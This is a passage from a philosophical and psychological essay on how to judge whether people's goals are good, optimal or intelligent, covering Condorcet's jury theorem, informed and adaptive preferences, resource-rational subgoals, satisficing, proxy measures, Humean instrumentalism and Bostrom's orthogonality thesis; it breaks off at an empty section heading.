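Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to describe thinking without judging it. They distinguish an evaluative "ought", as in "Poverty should not exist", from a directive one, as in "You must take the second exit from the roundabout", which tells a driver how to reach his destination. They accept directive "oughts", and will call people rational insofar as they achieve their personal goals. That standard doesn't help us judge a choice of goal, because it takes the goals as given.

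Several commentators replied that nobody can do without norms. Foss, in *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), argues that researchers can't pick out intelligent behaviour to study unless they see it as good for the organism. Girotto gives the example of people who would rather bet that two events will both happen than that the first will. They lose whenever the first happens without the second, so the bet is against their own interests, and a researcher who refused to call it a mistake would be withholding useful advice. Weinberg doubts that scientists could stop thinking in normative terms if they tried, and recommends that they state their evaluative commitments openly.

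The two sides disagree more about psychology than about evaluation. Elqayam and Evans grant that anyone who wants to improve thinking needs criteria for telling good thinking from bad. In their example, therapists treating compulsive gamblers start from the judgement that the gambling is bad for the gambler. They insist only that such criteria come before the data. *From Is to Ought* (Elqayam and Over, 2016) describes a middle position, "soft normativism", which gives norms a limited role alongside description. Someone assessing goals, much like the therapist, needs norms from the start.

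Behaviour can still give an evaluator reason to reconsider her norms. When people do something surprising, Hahn recommends that researchers look for an interpretation on which it is sensible, but she calls the data "prompts, not normative justification". Suppose thousands of people spend their weekends growing very expensive carrots on allotments. An evaluator who had counted only the carrots as a benefit should wonder what else the gardeners get out of it. She might discover that they value the company, but she could not tell whether company is worth having from the number of gardeners alone.

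### When agreement is evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and three judges each have a 60% chance of choosing it, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

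Adding up the same kind of terms for 101 judges, for every majority from 51 to 101, gives a probability of about 98% that the majority is right. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. So whether adding judges helps or harms depends on whether each judge does better than chance.

A goal's popularity is evidence that it is good when people are more likely to choose it if it is good than if it is bad. If judges are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct, each independent vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If people would have chosen the goal whether or not it was good, perhaps because their parents chose it, the multiplier is 1 and even unanimous agreement provides no evidence that the goal is good.

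Independence matters as much as accuracy. If 100 of the judges simply copy the first, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like the first judge. Shared information can have a similar effect without any copying. Suppose that it is sound 80% of the time, and each judge then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each judge has only a 20% chance. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall:

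0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

A majority of 101 judges will almost always be right when the information they share is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Because that information is sound about 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges would not improve that.

Majorities can be wrong when something misleads most people in the same direction. Girotto recalls an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a list of 19 men and 20 women. Most participants judged that there were more men, because the men were more famous and so came to mind more easily. Famous careers may likewise seem more common, and more attainable, than they are.

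People's judgements about personal goals often break Condorcet's assumptions. People copy their friends, and they learn about careers and marriages from the same films. They may also do worse than chance on some questions. In Molinaro and colleagues' fishing game, people tended to stick with half-full nets for too long, so a majority would often have voted to switch too late. Having more than two options is less of a problem. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular option is still likely to be right in a large group if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

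The most troublesome assumption in using a vote to judge a goal is that one answer is right for everybody. People deciding whether to train as surgeons are each answering a question about themselves. Someone who faints at the sight of blood and someone with a talent for surgery should answer differently, and both could be right. At best, a vote would show what suits most of the voters, which would help a particular person only if she resembled them in the ways that matter.

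The theorem also assumes that some goals are right regardless of how people vote. If a goal is good for someone because she wants it, then her wanting it is not evidence of a separate fact, and other people's votes have little bearing on whether it is good for her.

Agreement is most useful when people consider the same question and have relevant experience that they acquired separately. Most people who have lived with chronic pain want to be rid of it, and it would be unreasonable to ignore them. For a more specific goal, such as leaving a city for a farm, an evaluator would learn more from thirty people who have lived in both places than from a national poll.

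### How well people choose by their own lights

Whether people do better than chance is partly an empirical question, and researchers can investigate it without imposing their own values. Baron suggests comparing people's choices with their own standards for judging outcomes. He treats a conflict between the two as evidence, though not proof, that the choice is wrong rather than the standards.

People do sometimes reject their own methods of choosing. In another reply to Elqayam and Evans, Stanovich cites a study in which people had to predict which of several outcomes would occur. They predicted each outcome about as often as it occurred. When the researchers described the alternative of always predicting the most likely outcome, the participants rated it better than their own method. The random adviser who tells 70% of her clients to pursue goal A makes the same mistake, and she might also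 give up her method if someone explained the alternative.

Decisions about jobs and relationships are harder to study. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, adults in an American telephone survey, and students at Cornell. One question was about a choice between a job paying $80,000 a year with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. Respondents reported which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

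The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. When they differed, people systematically chose the higher income more often than they expected it to make them happier. The researchers also asked about other effects of each option. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain the choices.

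The other 17% of choices aren't necessarily errors. Someone who takes the better-paid job to put her children through university may know that she will be less happy and not regret it. The study therefore gives as much reason to doubt happiness as a measure of good choices as to doubt the choices themselves. It also can't show how people would really have chosen or how happy they would have been. Asking the same people both questions may have inflated the agreement, because people like to seem consistent.

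In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied real decisions by setting up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, on questions ranging from whether to grow a beard to whether to leave a job or a partner. Heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed participants two months and six months later.

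The coin matters because people who left their jobs might be happier than people who stayed simply because they had better prospects to begin with. Chance alone decided who got heads, so the heads and tails groups should have been alike at the start. Nobody had to obey the coin, but people who got heads were considerably more likely to make a change. Among people facing important decisions, those who got heads were also happier six months later.

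Levitt estimated the effect of the change itself by dividing the difference in average happiness between the groups by the difference in the share of people who made a change. Suppose heads raised that share by 10 percentage points and average happiness by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by causing changes, the people who changed because of it would have gained an average of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 points.

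In the 2016 working paper, this method gave gains of 5.2 points for leaving a job and 2.7 for ending a relationship. Those numbers are too large to trust. The division magnifies small biases as well as real effects, so in the example a spurious difference of 0.1 between the groups would add one point to the estimate. The direction of the result is more believable. If people on the verge of a decision weighed their options accurately, changing should on average have made little difference to their happiness. It seems to have made them happier, which suggests that they were too cautious.

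The sample is a serious limitation. The participants had mostly heard of the project through Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they were undecided enough to consult a coin, so their results don't show that a contented employee should resign. Many participants didn't answer the later surveys, and those whose changes had worked out may have been more willing to reply. Participants also reported their own changes and their own happiness, and someone who has just left her husband after a coin toss has a motive to believe she was right. Levitt surveyed friends and relatives as a check, but they may only have known what the participants told them.

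### What people would want if they knew more

A natural fix is to replace what people want with their informed preference, which is what they would want if they were fully informed and reasoning well. This works very well in simple cases. Gold, Colman and Pulford borrow an example in which people make a snap choice between 96 × 69 cents and 87 × 78 cents. Most choose the first, but they quickly change their minds when they learn that the products are 6,624 and 6,786, and nobody would insist that their first choice was authoritative.

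Richard Brandt worked out a version for people's basic desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", an imagined process in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody tries to sway her with praise or rewards. A man who wants to be a barrister because he pictures himself making speeches all day might lose the desire as he keeps thinking about the paperwork. Brandt would then call it irrational. If the desire persisted, it would be rational, even if the man had picked it up from his parents for no good reason.

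The information in Brandt's test may change the person it is meant to help. A fully informed tourist would not want a map, but the real tourist needs one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton called Lonnie-Plus, would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. So what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want in his actual situation.

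David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be this well informed. Reading descriptions of whole lives is not enough to compare them, because some things must be experienced to be understood. But if the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. She can't learn what it is like to grow up Amish and know little of other ways of living if she has just spent forty years as a film producer. If she forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories at once, she may have no single point of view from which to compare them. She might also see her real self much as people see a future with severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited life is not worth living.

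In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raised the related objection that knowing more facts does not by itself make someone a good judge of another person's life. To appreciate every possible life from the inside, a person would need a very different character from her own. She could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should have any authority over her.

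One reply is to require less information. James Griffin had already proposed in *Well-Being* (1986) that a desire is informed if the person who has it properly appreciates the nature of what she wants, which doesn't take omniscience. To choose between scales and sight-reading, the pianist preparing for her exam needs to know that the board has cut the marks for scales, and perhaps what a doctor thinks of her forearm. She doesn't need to have lived as a film producer. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strong against defining a person's good as what an all-knowing version of her would want, but much weaker against using her better-informed choices as evidence of it.

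The modest version does need someone to decide which information is relevant and how to present it, because true and vivid facts can influence people more than their importance warrants. For example, watching a film about injuries every morning might put a runner off running, even though her own risk was tiny. It would be odd to conclude from this that running had never been good for her.

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why someone who thinks that desires make things good should discount uninformed desires. If the reason is that informed people are better at detecting what is good, then goodness seems to exist independently of their desires, as Moore would have expected. Sobel, who came to defend the view that a person's good depends on her attitudes, replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are for or against.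 Lonnie wants milk as he imagines it, but the milk he would get is different, so on Sobel's account information serves Lonnie's own attitudes. An evaluator need not choose between these views, since both give a reason to prefer Lonnie's informed choice to his uninformed one.

### Wants shaped by deprivation

Even well-informed people's judgement may not be good evidence if their wants have adapted to bad conditions. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this process, which the fox neither intends nor notices, from deliberately learning to want what one can have. For example, a runner who accepts that she will never finish a marathon can train herself to enjoy shorter races without fooling herself about marathons.

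Judging people's needs by what they say they lack can do serious harm. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows reported being ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so they were very unlikely to be that much healthier. Sen's explanation was that they had learned to expect little and complain little. An evaluator who relied on these reports would have sent doctors to the widowers instead of the widows.

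Brandt's test may not help here. A woman who has never expected to go to school may learn all about its benefits and still not want it for herself, because learning about school does not give her the experience of having it as a real possibility. If her indifference lasted through the whole test, Brandt would have to call it rational.

Dismissing what deprived people want would also be a mistake. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that many apparently adaptive preferences are sensible compromises. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry but have decided that a quarrel with her husband's family would harm her more than the extra food would help. She needs better options more than different preferences. Outsiders who treat her as deluded are likely to misjudge her situation and may take away an arrangement she depends on.

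Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that work against flourishing, and if the person would probably change it after reflection and in better conditions. An evaluator can sometimes test the last of these. Suppose a mother keeps her daughters at home when the nearest school is two hours' walk away. If a free school opens next door and she enrols them in the first week, she probably objected to the walk.

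## Judging whether a goal is optimal

People's choices can suggest that a goal is good, but "optimal" is a stronger and more exact word. Someone who calls a goal optimal claims that it has the highest expected value, by a stated objective, of all the feasible goals, given the agent's information, time horizon and costs. In symbols, a goal *g* is optimal if, for every feasible goal *h*,

E[*V*(*g*, *T*) − *C*(*g*) | *I*] ≥ E[*V*(*h*, *T*) − *C*(*h*) | *I*]

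*V* is the value, as measured by the objective, of what happens up to time *T* if the agent adopts the goal. *C* is the cost of choosing the goal, keeping it in mind and pursuing it, and *I* is the agent's information. E is the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

### The parts of the claim

An evaluator should state the objective before looking at the choice, because every choice maximises something. If a man spends his savings on lottery tickets, one can always say he was maximising the number of tickets he owned. An objective made up afterwards to fit the choice can't count in the choice's favour.

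Using expected value keeps an evaluator from judging luck. It can account for the risk of ruin if the objective does. Betting 95% of one's points maximised the expected score in the betting task because the objective was the score itself. Suppose instead that a player cares about the logarithm of her points, which falls steeply as the points approach zero. With a 60% chance of winning, she maximises expected value by betting only 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of her points, if the rules allow it.

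The feasible goals are the ones this agent could adopt. If the evaluator includes goals that are out of reach, nearly every choice looks poor, and if she leaves out good alternatives, a mediocre choice can look optimal. Some sets of options have no best member. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) borrows John Pollock's example of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that he would always do better to wait another day. No day is optimal, and if he held out for one he would never drink the wine. Schmidtz suggests that he set a limit, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then. House hunters do something similar when they decide in advance how long to look and how much to spend. An optimum can therefore depend on limits the agent chose, and an evaluator may ask whether those limits were sensible.

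If a claim that a goal is optimal doesn't specify whose information counts, an evaluator can condemn the choice using facts that nobody had at the time. Agents can also get more information. For example, a learner who doesn't know how quickly she would improve at the violin could add "try it for a month" to her list of feasible goals, and it may well be the best of them.

The time horizon matters because quick and slow methods produce results at different times. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) contrasts a piano student who memorises sequences of keys to play simple songs with one who studies theory and learns to read sheet music so that she can play a wider repertoire later.

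The mental effort a goal requires is easy to overlook when judging whether it is optimal. In the experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people could learn to treat abstract, unfamiliar stimuli as rewards because they signalled success at a goal, but they learned less well from such outcomes. The proposed explanation is that keeping a goal in mind uses mental resources that would otherwise go into learning. A goal that seems slightly better may therefore not be worth the effort of remembering it.

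### Ten hours of practice

An invented example shows how much the choice of goal depends on the objective. A learner has ten hours, can make one attempt an hour, and must pick one of two skills to practise. If she practises skill X, her success rate at it will rise steadily from 90% to 95%. If she practises skill Y, her success rate at it will rise steadily from 20% to 80%. Her success rate at the other skill will stay the same.

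| Objective | Practise X | Practise Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes during practice | 10 × 0.925 = 9.25 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Mean final success rate on both skills | (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575 | (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85 |
| Final success rate if she needs X 95% of the time | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9125 | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.895 |

X is optimal if she wants successes while she practises. Y is optimal if she wants to be good at both skills, but X is optimal again if she will nearly always need X. The facts about her learning are the same in every row. Two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about what she should practise, and they wouldn't settle it by measuring her progress more precisely. They would have to discuss what the practice is for. (Anyone who counts successes during practice can also defend GPT-5 for repeating the one recipe it knew in the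 potion game of Molinaro and colleagues.)

How often she will need each skill is a factual question, and it can decide which one she should practise. Practising X raises her success rate at X by 0.05, and practising Y raises her success rate at Y by 0.60. So if she cares about her success rate when she uses the skills, X is the better choice only if she will need it more than twelve times as often as Y, or more than about 92% of the time.

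Sometimes one goal is better than another by every proposed objective. Suppose she would need a third skill, Z, as often as Y, but ten hours of practice would raise her success rate at Z from 20% to only 60%. She would have fewer successes while practising Z than while practising Y, and a lower success rate afterwards. So an evaluator can rule out Z without deciding which objective is right.

### What learners can aim for

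Unlike this learner, real learners don't know in advance how much they will improve, so researchers who study how people and machines choose what to practise have looked for objectives that a learner can estimate while practising.

One possible criterion is intermediate difficulty, which means choosing goals the learner reaches about half the time. She has little left to learn from goals she always reaches, and she may be unable to learn anything yet from goals she never reaches. But this criterion can also select goals she will never get better at, such as guessing coin tosses, which she would get right half the time.

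Novelty is another possible criterion. A learner who prefers goals unlike the ones she has already tried won't get stuck repeating one skill. But she could endlessly find new things that aren't worth learning, such as memorizing the next page of the phone book.

Learning progress avoids the problem with coin tosses, because a learner's guesses about them don't improve with practice. In the example, she would gain 6 percentage points an hour on Y and 0.5 on X, so she would practise Y. If she counts the size of the change and ignores its direction, she will also go back to skills she is getting worse at.

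She could still choose the wrong skill if she considered only learning progress, which doesn't measure how useful a skill is. If she needs X 95% of the time and Y 5% of the time, an hour on X adds 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 points to her overall success rate, and an hour on Y adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. X is the better choice, even though she would improve at Y twelve times as fast.

Current progress can also be a poor guide to future progress. In *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, Son and Sethi (2006) worked out mathematically how a student should divide her study time. If each extra hour on an item adds less than the hour before, she should spend more time on the items she knows least well. If learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, the best division depends, sometimes in complicated ways, on how much time she has. Suppose the first three hours on a hard sonata add one mark to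 an exam result and the next three add twelve, while an easy piece adds two marks every three hours. With three hours, she should practise the easy piece. With six, she should practise the sonata, although after three hours that would look like a mistake. Son and Sethi remark that researchers on this subject often invoke optimality informally, and the example shows why that is risky.

People can sometimes tell that they are making progress before their results improve. Someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until she opens it, but each new combination she rules out brings her closer. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress. They tested whether it affects people's choices in the original potion experiment, which supplied the human data for the later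 comparison with language models. For each potion, they measured how much of the search remained:

1 − (different sequences tried / possible sequences)

If a player tries six of the 12 sequences for a two-ingredient potion without success, this number falls from 1 to 0.5. The researchers set it to 0 once the player found the recipe.

They then compared five models of how the 175 participants chose potions. Every model included how often the participant had succeeded with each potion. Some also included ordinary learning progress, latent learning progress or whether a recipe was built from simpler ones. The researchers estimated how well each model accounted for the participants, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that added only latent learning progress scored 0.63, and the model that added ordinary learning progress scored 0.12. Most participants seem to have chosen potions they were close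 to working out.

This is good evidence about how people choose goals, but it doesn't show that they choose well. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they played, and latent learning progress helped to explain the choices in all four, including those of people who learned badly. The largest group, of 75 people, got 86% of the potions right in the final test, while a group of 39 got 27%. Eight people kept repeating a few potions they had already mastered. They succeeded 67% of the time when they could choose the potion, but only 46% of the time when they couldn't.

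The most successful group relied on latent learning progress more heavily than the others. This suggests that choosing goals this way may help, but the researchers grouped people by performance, and fast learners may rely on it more because they find it easier to keep track of what they have tried. To justify choosing by latent learning progress, someone would have to say what the learning is for, ask some people to choose this way and others to choose differently, and see who did better by that objective.

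### The cost of deciding

A learner who compared all her possible goals in this much detail would have no time left to practise. Resource-rational analysis, a way of modelling how people think, deals with this by counting the time and effort of thinking as part of the problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, describes the result as "optimality under constraints" rather than a departure from optimality.

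Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, give the formula for a heuristic, or practical rule for deciding:

resource rationality = expected *u*(result) − expected cost(*t*, *ρ*)

Here *u* is how much the person values the result, and the cost is what she gives up by spending mental resources *ρ* on the decision for time *t*. The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest total of those her brain can carry out. Suppose she is choosing an evening class. If she spent a whole weekend comparing classes, she would find one worth 10 to her, at a cost of 4. If she took the first one that fits her timetable, she would get one worth 8, at a cost of 1. She nets 6 by comparing and 7 by taking the first, so she should take the first.

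*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to subgoals, the intermediate goals people set on the way to a larger one. In one example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office but has rarely made that trip. She often stops at a café roughly on the way, and it may be easier to plan a route to the café and then another from there. In the paper's formula, the value of heading for a subgoal is minus the number of steps in the route, minus the time it takes to plan it, averaged over the routes the planner might come up with.

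In an invented example, the direct route takes 10 steps and 30 units of planning, while the route through the café takes 12 steps and 13 units of planning. The direct route scores −40 and the café route −25, so she should go via the café. This result depends on the assumption that a step counts as much as a unit of planning. If her feet hurt and each step counts ten times as much, the direct route scores −130 and the café route −133, so she should take the direct route.

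The best subgoals also depend on how the agent plans, so a subgoal that is optimal for one agent can add work for another with the same final goal. Correa and colleagues compared different search methods on the same grid. A subgoal halfway to the destination saved work for a method that searches outwards from the start in order of distance, but added work for one that moves at random, because random moves may well reach the destination without passing through the halfway point.

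A good subgoal doesn't have to lie on the shortest route. *A space of goals* discusses "aiming off", in which mountaineers in poor visibility deliberately head to one side of their destination. If they aim well to the left of a bridge, they will know to turn right when they reach the river. They walk further but need less information to find the bridge.

To test whether people choose subgoals in this way, Correa and colleagues had 806 people each learn one of 30 networks of eight places, then asked where they would stop on various trips. Among theories that derive subgoals from some purpose they serve, a version of the resource-rational theory predicted the answers best. A simpler measure, how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted them even better. The researchers suggest that people may use something like this measure as an approximation that takes little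 computation. That would make sense, because finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task itself.

It is less clear how much the subgoals helped. People who chose subgoals more often did take shorter routes, but good navigators may just use subgoals more. The instructions also told everyone that subgoals might be helpful.

### A computed subgoal on trial

Singhi and colleagues went a step further by computing a subgoal and testing whether it helped people. In their game, the player manages a farm on an alien planet for 20 rounds and tries to bring the levels of five "crops" close to zero using costly resources. The crops affect one another. One of them, Crowding, also feeds on itself, so it grows out of control unless the player deals with it early. The score is

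0.2 + 0.3*x* − 0.005*y*

where *x* is the number of rounds in which the player meets the goal and *y* is the amount of resources used. The score can't fall below zero.

The researchers simulated players who look only one round ahead, because this model had best described the largest share of participants in an earlier study. They had a computer search for the subgoal that most improved the simulated players' average score. To keep the search manageable, they considered only single subgoals involving two crops. The best one was to get Crowding within 2 of zero and another crop, Space Worms, within 6 of four before turning to the final goal. It raised the simulated players' average score about tenfold, from 0.069 to 0.696.

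The results with people were much weaker. The researchers recruited 441 people online, and the 302 who passed a practice trial played the full game. They gave 150 of these players the subgoal and the other 152 only the final goal. Players with the subgoal scored 1.33 on average and players without it scored 1.23, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). More of the players with the subgoal scored above zero (43% compared with 32%), and they used fewer resources (494 units compared with 860). Both differences were significant. The median of another measure, which combined distance from the final goal with resources used, was half as large for players with the subgoal, but that difference was not significant.

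Singhi and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that the runaway growth of Crowding made scores extremely variable, so even large differences were hard to confirm. A difference in skill may also explain the gap between simulation and experiment. People without a subgoal averaged 1.23, while simulated players without one averaged 0.069, so the people were already far better at the game than the players for whom the researchers had optimised the subgoal. A subgoal that helps someone who plans only one round ahead may not do much for someone who already plans three rounds ahead.

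The study also compared the computed subgoal only with having no subgoal, so it can't show that the subgoal was better than one players could have set for themselves, let alone optimal for them. The simulated players had limited foresight, but the score didn't include mental effort, which the researchers suggest adding in future work. I see the experiment as a promising demonstration of how to compute a subgoal, with weak evidence that this one helps.

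### Settling for good enough

Resource-rational choosers are still maximising, whereas a satisficer, Herbert Simon's term, stops looking once she finds an option that is good enough. Schmidtz describes satisficing and optimising as different stopping rules. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until she reaches the end of the line or runs out of time, and then takes the best meal she has seen.

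A more sophisticated optimiser also counts the cost of looking. She keeps looking for a house as long as the chance of finding a better one, multiplied by how much better it would be, exceeds the cost of continuing. If she has a 10% chance of finding a house worth $5,000 more to her, she should be willing to spend up to $500 on looking. A satisficer doesn't need to estimate either the chance of finding a better house or how much better it would be. Schmidtz mentions a colleague, Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85%, so he bought it.

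Schmidtz objects to the reply that Rosenberg was really maximising once the time and effort of searching are counted, because he thinks it assumes calculations that people don't make and often couldn't. Someone buying toothpaste could try to find the exact point at which looking for a better brand stops being worthwhile, but she would have to research her chances of finding one, and toothpaste doesn't matter enough for that. For larger decisions, such as whether to fight for a cause or stay with one's family, the probabilities and values may be unavailable.

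Schmidtz concludes that satisficing is often the best way to pursue a particular goal because it leaves time and energy for the rest of life, and so helps life as a whole go as well as possible. Michael Slote disagrees, arguing in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that a person can rationally settle for less than the best even when getting the best would require no further sacrifice. For example, someone selling a house might accept a good offer at once because he is modest in what he wants, even though he could safely wait a few days for a higher one.

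To test Slote's view, Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives two offers at once, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. The seller considers both satisfactory but prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too. This seems right to me. If the seller has no use for another $10,000, the two offers are equally good by his own objective, and either is optimal. If he does have a use for it, he needs a reason to turn it down, such as liking the buyer who offered less.

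Satisficing is still a rival to maximising as a way of judging goals, because the evaluator only has to check the goal against a threshold, without listing all the feasible goals or estimating what each is worth. But she has to defend the threshold, which is no easier than defending an objective. Schmidtz notes that people's idea of what is good enough tends to rise with their expectations, so someone could meet every threshold she set and never be satisfied.

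### The objective and its measure

A proof that a goal is optimal shows only that it best serves some objective, so whether the goal is good still depends on whether the objective is good. The madman who wants a nuclear war could choose his targets optimally by the number of cities destroyed without wasting thought on the choice. In the resource-rational formula, *u* is whatever the person values, so the formula cannot be used to judge whether those values are good. Whether we can use reasoning to criticise something that a person wants for its own sake is a separate question.

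People may also have several objectives and no agreed way to weigh them. Schmidtz borrows Isaac Levi's example of a man torn between pacifism and patriotism. Enlisting may be his best option by one ideal and his worst by the other, and there may be no further objective that settles how much each should count. He still has to choose, but an evaluator who called his choice optimal would be relying on her own weighting of the two ideals.

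Even the right objective can be hard to measure, so evaluators often rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and is supposed to correlate with the objective. Suppose the learner with ten hours wants to be good at both skills, but her teacher judges the practice by how many attempts succeed. If she maximises successes, she will practise X and finish with a mean success rate of 0.575. Practising the other skill would give her 0.85, so if she tossed a coin to choose the skill, she could expect (0.575 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.7125. She would therefore do better to choose at random than to maximise this proxy.

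A proxy can be right on average and still mislead people who pick whatever scores highest on it. Suppose ten goals are each worth 10, but the evaluator's measure is off by 2, upwards or downwards with equal probability and independently for each goal. An eleventh goal is worth 11, and she measures it exactly. She will pass over the eleventh goal whenever at least one of the others happens to score 12, which has a probability of

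1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

So she will almost always choose one of the worse goals and think it is worth 12 when it is worth 10. If she looked at more goals with the same rough measure, she would be even more likely to make this mistake. The errors that matter most are in the highest scores, so an evaluator who wants to check a proxy should start by re-examining the goals with those scores.

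## Judging whether a goal is intelligent

Calling a choice of goal intelligent credits the chooser with good reasoning, so an evaluator needs to know what people can assess by reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether people can ever find fault with a final end (a goal pursued for its own sake) by reasoning about it.

### The instrumentalist view

Instrumentalists hold that practical reasoning concerns only means. They usually trace this view to Hume, who wrote in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. He didn't recommend these preferences, but he thought that desires can't be mistaken because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. In his example of someone who wants a fruit because they wrongly believe it is delicious, the mistake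 is strictly speaking in the belief.

Hume may have been more radical than the instrumentalists who claim him as a predecessor. If only beliefs can be unreasonable, then a person who ignores the means to her own ends is not unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who wants to live and knows he must go through the open window, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, but his reasoning is badly flawed. Modern instrumentalists therefore usually count failing to take the means to one's ends as a fault, even when it involves no false belief.

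Instrumentalists can also criticise some goals. On one common version of their view, people have reason to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present desires, taken together. By this standard, a man who most wants to avoid ruin makes a mistake if he adopts a goal that will ruin him. But if he most wants to be ruined, an instrumentalist has no further objection.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, argues that Hume meant exactly what he wrote and that his view has unacceptable consequences. Piper's examples include John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass, and the millionaire Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. If such people pursue their ends efficiently, an instrumentalist has to call them rational. The instrumentalist can answer that "rational" here means only that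 their reasoning contains no mistake, and that their lives may still be sad or unhealthy. This answer is consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the thought that the grass-counter has chosen stupidly.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies a similar idea to artificial minds. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

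Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that they are all equally likely or equally easy to build.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right about desire. Even if some beliefs about what is good can motivate people by themselves, a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

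The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means skill at achieving goals, a brilliant grass-counter is easy to imagine. Someone who thinks intelligence also includes choosing goals wisely would deny that he is brilliant, but could agree that he plans well. Bostrom leaves room for this view by distinguishing intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers think includes sensitivity to what is worth wanting.

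A well-known formal definition has the same limitation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 3-bit description gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit description gets a weight of 1/32.

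In this definition, each environment sets the agent's goal by determining what earns a reward. An environment's weight depends only on how simple it is. If an environment that rewards counting sand and one that rewards curing a disease have equally long descriptions, equal success in each adds the same amount to the score. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can achieve many kinds of goal, but not that it would choose good ones.

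### Pain on a future Tuesday

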